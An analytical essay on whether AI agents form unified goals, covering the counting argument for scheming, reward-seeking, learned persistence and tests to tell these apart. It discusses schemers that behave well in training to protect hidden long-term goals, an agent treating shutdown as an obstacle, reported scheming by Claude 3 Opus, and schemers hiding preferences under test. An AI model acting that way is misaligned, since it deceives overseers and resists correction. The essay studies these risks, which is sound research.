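Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) introduced the terms goal realism and goal reductionism while attacking the counting argument, one reason to expect scheming. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had discussed the argument in an earlier report. According to this argument, a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well in training whatever it wanted later. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so training seems likely to produce one.

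Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't learn to add. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. It could give any answers to the remaining pairs, and nearly all possible sets of answers are wrong, yet such networks do learn to add.

Someone could still defend the counting argument by claiming that it works for goals even though it fails for behaviour. This would require goals to be more basic than behaviour and to cause it. Goal realists accept this picture, in which a model has something like a slot that holds a goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve it. Goal reductionists think a model instead learns many rules of thumb, each triggered by particular situations.

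Belrose and Pope give several reasons to prefer the second picture. A network with a goal slot would have to keep information that might be useful for any possible goal, so a network specialised for its actual tasks should take fewer resources to train. They also argue that a goal inside a system need not control what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. But it wouldn't blackmail the administrators into cancelling surgery, because that looks nothing like the safe plans the classifier learned from.

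The example depends on a classifier that rates plans by how closely they resemble past ones. A system that predicted each plan's effects might well rate blackmail highly. An agent that works out how to repair an unfamiliar program must predict effects to some extent.

Their most philosophical argument is that an agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. But a thermostat's setting also can't change without changing when the heating would come on, and the setting still causes the heating to come on. The setting is also stored in something very like a slot.

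### Carlsmith's reply and other objections

Carlsmith replied that goals plainly help to explain what people do. Someone books a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they have in mind both the goal and how the flight will achieve it. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak sense. But he thinks the worry about scheming applies if models reason about explicit goals as strategically as people do.

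His example is good evidence that goals can be inner causes, but it involves only the goal of a single trip. The traveller may have no further goal that connects this trip with last week's work or next month's dentist appointment. So even if reductionism is wrong about goals in general, persistence across tasks may not require a unified goal.

Other critics objected that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning behaviourism, the view that psychology should describe behaviour without appeal to inner states. The reply was that behaviourism suits AI better, because training directly raises the probability of some actions and lowers that of others. Training does work this way, but that doesn't settle what happens inside the trained network. Hull also started from rewarded responses, and his theory came to include an anticipatory response that looks rather like a represented goal.

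Similarly, saying that a chess program "is trying to win" is far shorter than listing every position in which it takes a knight or moves a pawn, and it also lets us predict the program's moves in new positions. A reductionist can accept this summary and still deny that it names a separate part of the program. But the more new positions the summary covers, the less useful it is to insist that the program only has many separate habits.

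Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, criticized the addition example in the discussion of the essay. He argued that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so we cannot infer its goal from those answers. He was assuming a model that can already plan and deceive, and he doubted that this described current language models well.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. This seems too confident, because the failure of the counting argument would remove one reason to expect scheming without giving us a strong reason to expect its absence.

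### How a general habit could form without a common end

Learned persistence gives reductionists a good example of how separate lessons could together look like determination. Suppose a model trains on repairing programs, finding details in photographs and solving maths problems. In each kind of task, attempts that continue after a setback succeed more often than those that stop. Training therefore rewards persistence in all three, even though their outcomes are unrelated and a working program doesn't help the model find a street sign in a photograph.

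If the same part of the network responds to failure in all three tasks, training on each task strengthens it, while only one task strengthens what the network has learned about street signs. The result could be a tendency to continue after failure that also appears in a fourth kind of task, even though nothing in training gave the model an outcome to seek in all four.

Some of the evidence already described fits this account. In the locked-chest puzzle, learning to switch tools at some obstacles led models to switch at another obstacle where they had never tried the alternative tool in training. In the online shop, agents kept choosing and buying products after researchers replaced the task with meaningless letters.

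A goal realist can accept both theories' explanations of persistence and still believe the agent has a unified goal. A person can have a habit of finishing every crossword and also have a plan for the next ten years. The two theories therefore explain persistence without a unified goal, but they don't show that everything else the agent does can be explained without one.

### Why general does not mean unified

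A general disposition affects how an agent behaves on many tasks, while a unified goal gives those tasks a common end. Someone who finishes every crossword, argues over every parking ticket and spends all weekend on a broken boiler is generally stubborn, but those efforts serve no single purpose. Someone saving for a house may work overtime, cancel a holiday and take the bus, but would stop taking the bus if it became more expensive than driving.

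Learned industriousness is a theory of the first kind. Suppose an agent continues with task *i* only if

*V*ᵢ > *c* × *e*ᵢ,

where *V*ᵢ is the value of that task's outcome, *e*ᵢ is the effort required and *c* is how unpleasant each unit of effort is. In Eisenberger's theory, reward for hard work lowers *c*, which applies to every task. Each task keeps its own *V*ᵢ.

An agent might have three tasks that each need four units of effort, with outcomes worth 5, 3 and 1. If *c* is 1, the effort subtracts 4 from the value of each task, so the agent works only on the first. If training lowers *c* to 0.5, the effort subtracts only 2, so the agent works on the first two. It has become more persistent in general. But if the first outcome then becomes worthless, the agent gives up the first task and carries on with the second.

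With a unified goal, the values would depend on each other:

*V*ᵢ = *w* × *a*ᵢ,

where *w* is the value of the shared outcome and *a*ᵢ is how much task *i* contributes to it. If *w* falls to zero, the agent has no reason to continue with any of the tasks. This is why a devaluation test for a unified goal has to cover many tasks.

Training usually doesn't penalize a language model for effort, so *c* has no exact counterpart there. The distinction still applies if we replace *c* with a general readiness to continue, which can be the same on every task while the outcomes differ.

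Learned industriousness could become a unified goal only if *c* fell below zero, because the agent would then value effort for its own sake and seek out hard work. Eisenberger's theory doesn't require this. His industrious animals still took the easier way to a given reward, which suggests that they found effort less unpleasant but didn't seek it.

### How long and how well

Both theories mainly explain how long a learner keeps going or how hard it works. In most of the experiments, the learner already knew what to do. A rat in a runway can run or not run, and Capaldi's theory predicts how many failures there will be before the rat stops. Predicting this doesn't require explaining how the rat would invent a new way to reach the food.

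Suppose two agents each face 20 possible repairs, only one of which works. The first picks at random each time and needs 20 tries on average. The second uses the error message to rule out all but four repairs, so it needs four tries on average. With three such obstacles in a row, the averages are 60 tries and 12. A theory of persistence can explain why the first agent is still working on its 50th try. To explain why the second finishes so much sooner, we also need to know how it uses information about the problem.

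Reinforcement can supply some of this, as it did when models learned to switch tools in the locked-chest puzzle. But an agent can't have been rewarded before for a route that fits an unfamiliar obstacle. It must work out the route from more general knowledge, which probably requires some representation of what the repaired program should do.

This would be a goal for one task, which the reinforcement explanation allows. The two theories can therefore explain why the agent makes another attempt, while a goal within the task helps explain which attempt it makes.

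### Soares's argument from long tasks

Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that this steering toward an end is what matters. Long tasks bring surprises that no initial plan can cover. An agent that turned to something else after each surprise would rarely finish, so a successful agent must keep returning to some target. He calls this "wanting" in a behavioural sense and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. For example, if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples, we might reasonably say that it wanted to blend apples.

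A rough calculation supports the first part of his argument. Suppose an agent encounters 30 surprises during a long task. If each has a 10% chance of permanently diverting it, the agent reaches its target only 4% of the time, compared with 74% if the chance is 1%. To succeed at long tasks, an agent must therefore rarely be diverted by surprises, whatever the mechanism.

Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they wanted things like good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. An agent that has become very good at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

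A reductionist can accept much of Soares's argument, because he defines wanting by behaviour. The agent's instructions usually remain in the text it reads, so after each surprise it can reread them and work out what to do next. It could therefore finish a long task without a goal of its own. As one critic pointed out, a system that wants only what its prompt asks for will want something else when given another prompt. Soares's defenders answered that this still counts as wanting, which is fair, but it isn't the kind of wanting that would make an agent scheme.

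This answer assumes that agents take their targets from their instructions. The experiments that replaced or changed the task suggest that agents often take them from the situation instead. An agent that fills in a missing target from habit is harder to redirect than one that follows its prompt, even if it drops that target when the task ends.

Longer tasks also make the distinction between a task-specific goal and a unified goal less sharp. If an agent spends a year on one project, it may write code, manage a budget and negotiate with suppliers, all for the same outcome. That task's goal would guide its behaviour across very different situations, much as a unified goal would. The goal would still differ from a schemer's if it ended with the project and the agent did not hide it.

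In a later review of the essay, Byrnes agreed with its main point, that the persistence companies want from a useful agent is the same persistence that worries people concerned about losing control of one, but he called the point familiar. He also listed reasons why wanting a distant outcome need not be disastrous, though he didn't think any of the options would be easy. An agent could want even more strongly to act with integrity, developers could shape what it wants so that treachery doesn't become attractive in new situations, or people could stay involved and avoid building fully autonomous agents.

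### Why training can reward all of them

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that any pattern inside a model gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions are expected to lead to a particular result. Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest possible reward.

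- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence over the model's later behaviour.
- A schemer wants something that it can get only later, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that training will preserve its influence.
- A mixture of narrower drives, which they call a kludge, earns reward because each drive suits the situations in which it operates. One might favour passing tests, and another might favour trying again after an error.

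Suppose all three meet an error in training, fail nine times and succeed on the tenth try. The reward-seeker kept trying for the reward, the schemer to further its later plans, and the mixture because errors prompt it to try again. The scoring program gives each of them a 1, regardless of why it kept trying.

The same goes for an observer. By Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to how much more likely the evidence is under one than under the other:

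new odds = old odds × *P*(persistence | first) / *P*(persistence | second).

If persistence is 95% likely whether an agent is a schemer or a mixture of drives, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing it doesn't change the odds between the two. Seeing an agent try eleven ways round an obstacle should therefore make us neither more nor less confident that it is a schemer rather than a mixture of drives. Persistence is evidence only against explanations that make it unlikely, such as that the model has learned to give up early.

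The answer depends on how easily training produces a mixture of narrow drives compared with a more general motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris think that mixtures should do worse in new situations where no existing drive fits but the model can work out what would earn reward. Each time this happens, training should favour a more general motivation. But narrow drives may be quicker and more reliable, and developers may use so few kinds of scoring that one drive for each is enough. Language models are also first trained on human writing, and reinforcement learning may never find every behaviour that would earn more reward.

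Chance could matter as well. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) argues that when behaviours earn equal reward, whichever one a model explores early may become locked in. Suppose behaviours A and B both score 1 and behaviour C scores 0. If a group of four attempts happens to contain three of A, one of C and none of B, training favours A over B only because the group included A and not B. The next group will probably contain more of A. Two training runs with the same rewards might therefore produce equally persistent agents with different motivations.

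Mallen and Shlegeris also question the common assumption that scheming always serves the same long-term goal. Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some experiments and to protect its own long-term harmlessness in others. They note that it may have cared about both throughout. But if a goal can be active in some contexts and inactive in others, a model could scheme occasionally without one goal governing everything it does. Evidence against a fully unified goal would therefore not rule out scheming.

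Their model describes which behaviours training selects but leaves out much of what might happen afterwards, such as an agent reflecting on its own motives and changing them. The model also allows for "motivations" as small as closing every bracket in a program, so calling something a motivation in this sense doesn't settle the dispute between realists and reductionists.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

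*Physics of RL* (2026) turns one of these arguments into a mathematical model. It divides attempts into those in which a model reasons about how to earn reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. The average reward on a task is

*R* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*,

where *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, *a* is the average reward of those attempts and *b* is the average reward of the rest. Both *a* and *b* improve with practice. What the model learns on one task can also carry over to others, and the important assumption is that reasoning about reward carries over at least as well as the specific skills do.

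A simplified version shows why variety then matters. Suppose reasoning about reward starts with a lead of 0.2 over the specific skills, and the lead shrinks by 1% in each round of training as those skills catch up. The leads over all rounds add up to 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. Let each task also pass on half of its effect on *p* to every other task, while specific skills don't carry over at all. With *n* tasks, each round changes the log-odds of reasoning about reward by

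*p*(1 − *p*) × lead × (1 + (*n* − 1) / 2).

Because *p* appears in the formula, a rare kind of reasoning grows very slowly at first. It takes over only if the total push exceeds roughly 1/*p* at the start. Otherwise, the specific skills catch up while that reasoning is still rare.

| Attempts that reason about reward at the start | Tasks needed for it to take over |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10 |
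| 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 |

The full model has a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training has to be, and the boundary is nearly straight on a log-log plot. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reasoning about reward helped on average.

This resembles Eisenberger's finding that students who had trained on a mixture of tasks later wrote the longest essays. In both cases, variety strengthens what the tasks have in common. But his students all worked on the same total number of problems, whereas training in the toy model continues for as long as behaviour takes to settle. More importantly, he thought the value of effort carried over, while in the toy model reasoning about reward does.

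The equations don't depend on that choice. If we replace "reasons about reward" with "tries again after a failure", the same calculation applies to trained tenacity. Tenacity could spread with less varied training, because models already try again fairly often before this training, whereas explicit reasoning about reward may be very rare. As a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is also useful on many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. So the model gives a reason to expect varied training to favour general patterns, but it doesn't predict which of them will dominate.

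Reward-seeking has an advantage over tenacity when some tasks reward stopping. Suppose that on 80 of 100 tasks, continuing earns an average reward of 0.5 and stopping earns nothing, while on the other 20, stopping earns 0.5 and continuing earns nothing. An agent that always continues averages 0.4, and one that works out what each task rewards averages 0.5. An agent with separate habits for these tasks could also average 0.5, but its habits would give it little guidance on a new task. Training that rewards stopping on some tasks might therefore make agents less stubborn but more attentive to how they are scored.

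Varied training can also replace a simple habit with something closer to pursuit of the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Randomising the coin's position in a few percent of training levels fixed the problem.

*Physics of RL* derives all its results from equations, not from training language models. It describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task's specific skills does not improve attempts that reason about reward. Dropping that assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A proper test would measure how well each pattern carries over in a real model, then vary the number of training tasks.

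### What each view predicts

The explanations agree about an agent that meets an obstacle and keeps trying. They differ more when something else changes.

| Explanation | The task changes | Stopping now earns a reward | Two tasks conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits tied to situations | The old action continues if the situation looks the same | The agent learns to stop in similar situations | The situation in front of it decides |
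| General disposition to persist | The agent tries hard at whatever it is doing | It becomes less persistent on many tasks | It tends to stay with the task it has started |
| A goal for each task | It drops the old outcome and seeks the new one | It stops if the instructions make stopping part of the task | It follows any priority in the instructions |
| Reward-seeking | It works out what the new task rewards | It stops wherever it expects stopping to pay | It chooses the task with the higher expected reward |
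| Hidden long-term goal | It does the new task for the same hidden end | It stops where this costs the hidden end little | It favours that end when it thinks it safe |

A change of task is the easiest of the three to arrange, and current agents have already shown some of the behaviour in the first row. But it does little to separate a reward-seeker from a schemer, since both would usually do the new task well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a more direct method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They change what a model believes the scoring program rewards, so that the new belief conflicts with what the model would otherwise aim for. This is closer to making a rat dislike its food, because it changes the expected outcome without first rewarding a different action. A reward-seeker should follow its new belief, whereas a pure habit should hardly change.

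The results of rewarding an agent for stopping are harder to interpret. If the agent stopped only on tasks like those where stopping had been rewarded, that would suggest habits tied to situations. A wider change could mean either that a general disposition had weakened or that the agent had worked out what the developers now reward. The ten updates on the payphone problem changed answers in several subjects without using any reward, so a wide change is not a reliable sign of reward-seeking. Asking the agent is not reliable either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) reports that questions about reward can prompt such long reasoning about the purpose of the test that the answers fit almost any interpretation.

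The most direct test of a unified goal is to make two tasks conflict, because a general tendency to persist gives an agent no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Researchers could give an agent two unfinished jobs and only enough tokens to complete one. If it only tends to persist, it should usually stay with the job it started first, and reversing the order should reverse its choice. An agent with a unified goal should choose the job that better serves that goal, regardless of order, and should switch if the other job comes to serve it better. Researchers would have to keep difficulty and expected reward equal, since a reward-seeker or an agent that likes hard problems would also choose consistently. A schemer might hide its preference if it suspected a test, so a choice that depended on order would be stronger evidence of a habit than of the absence of a hidden goal.
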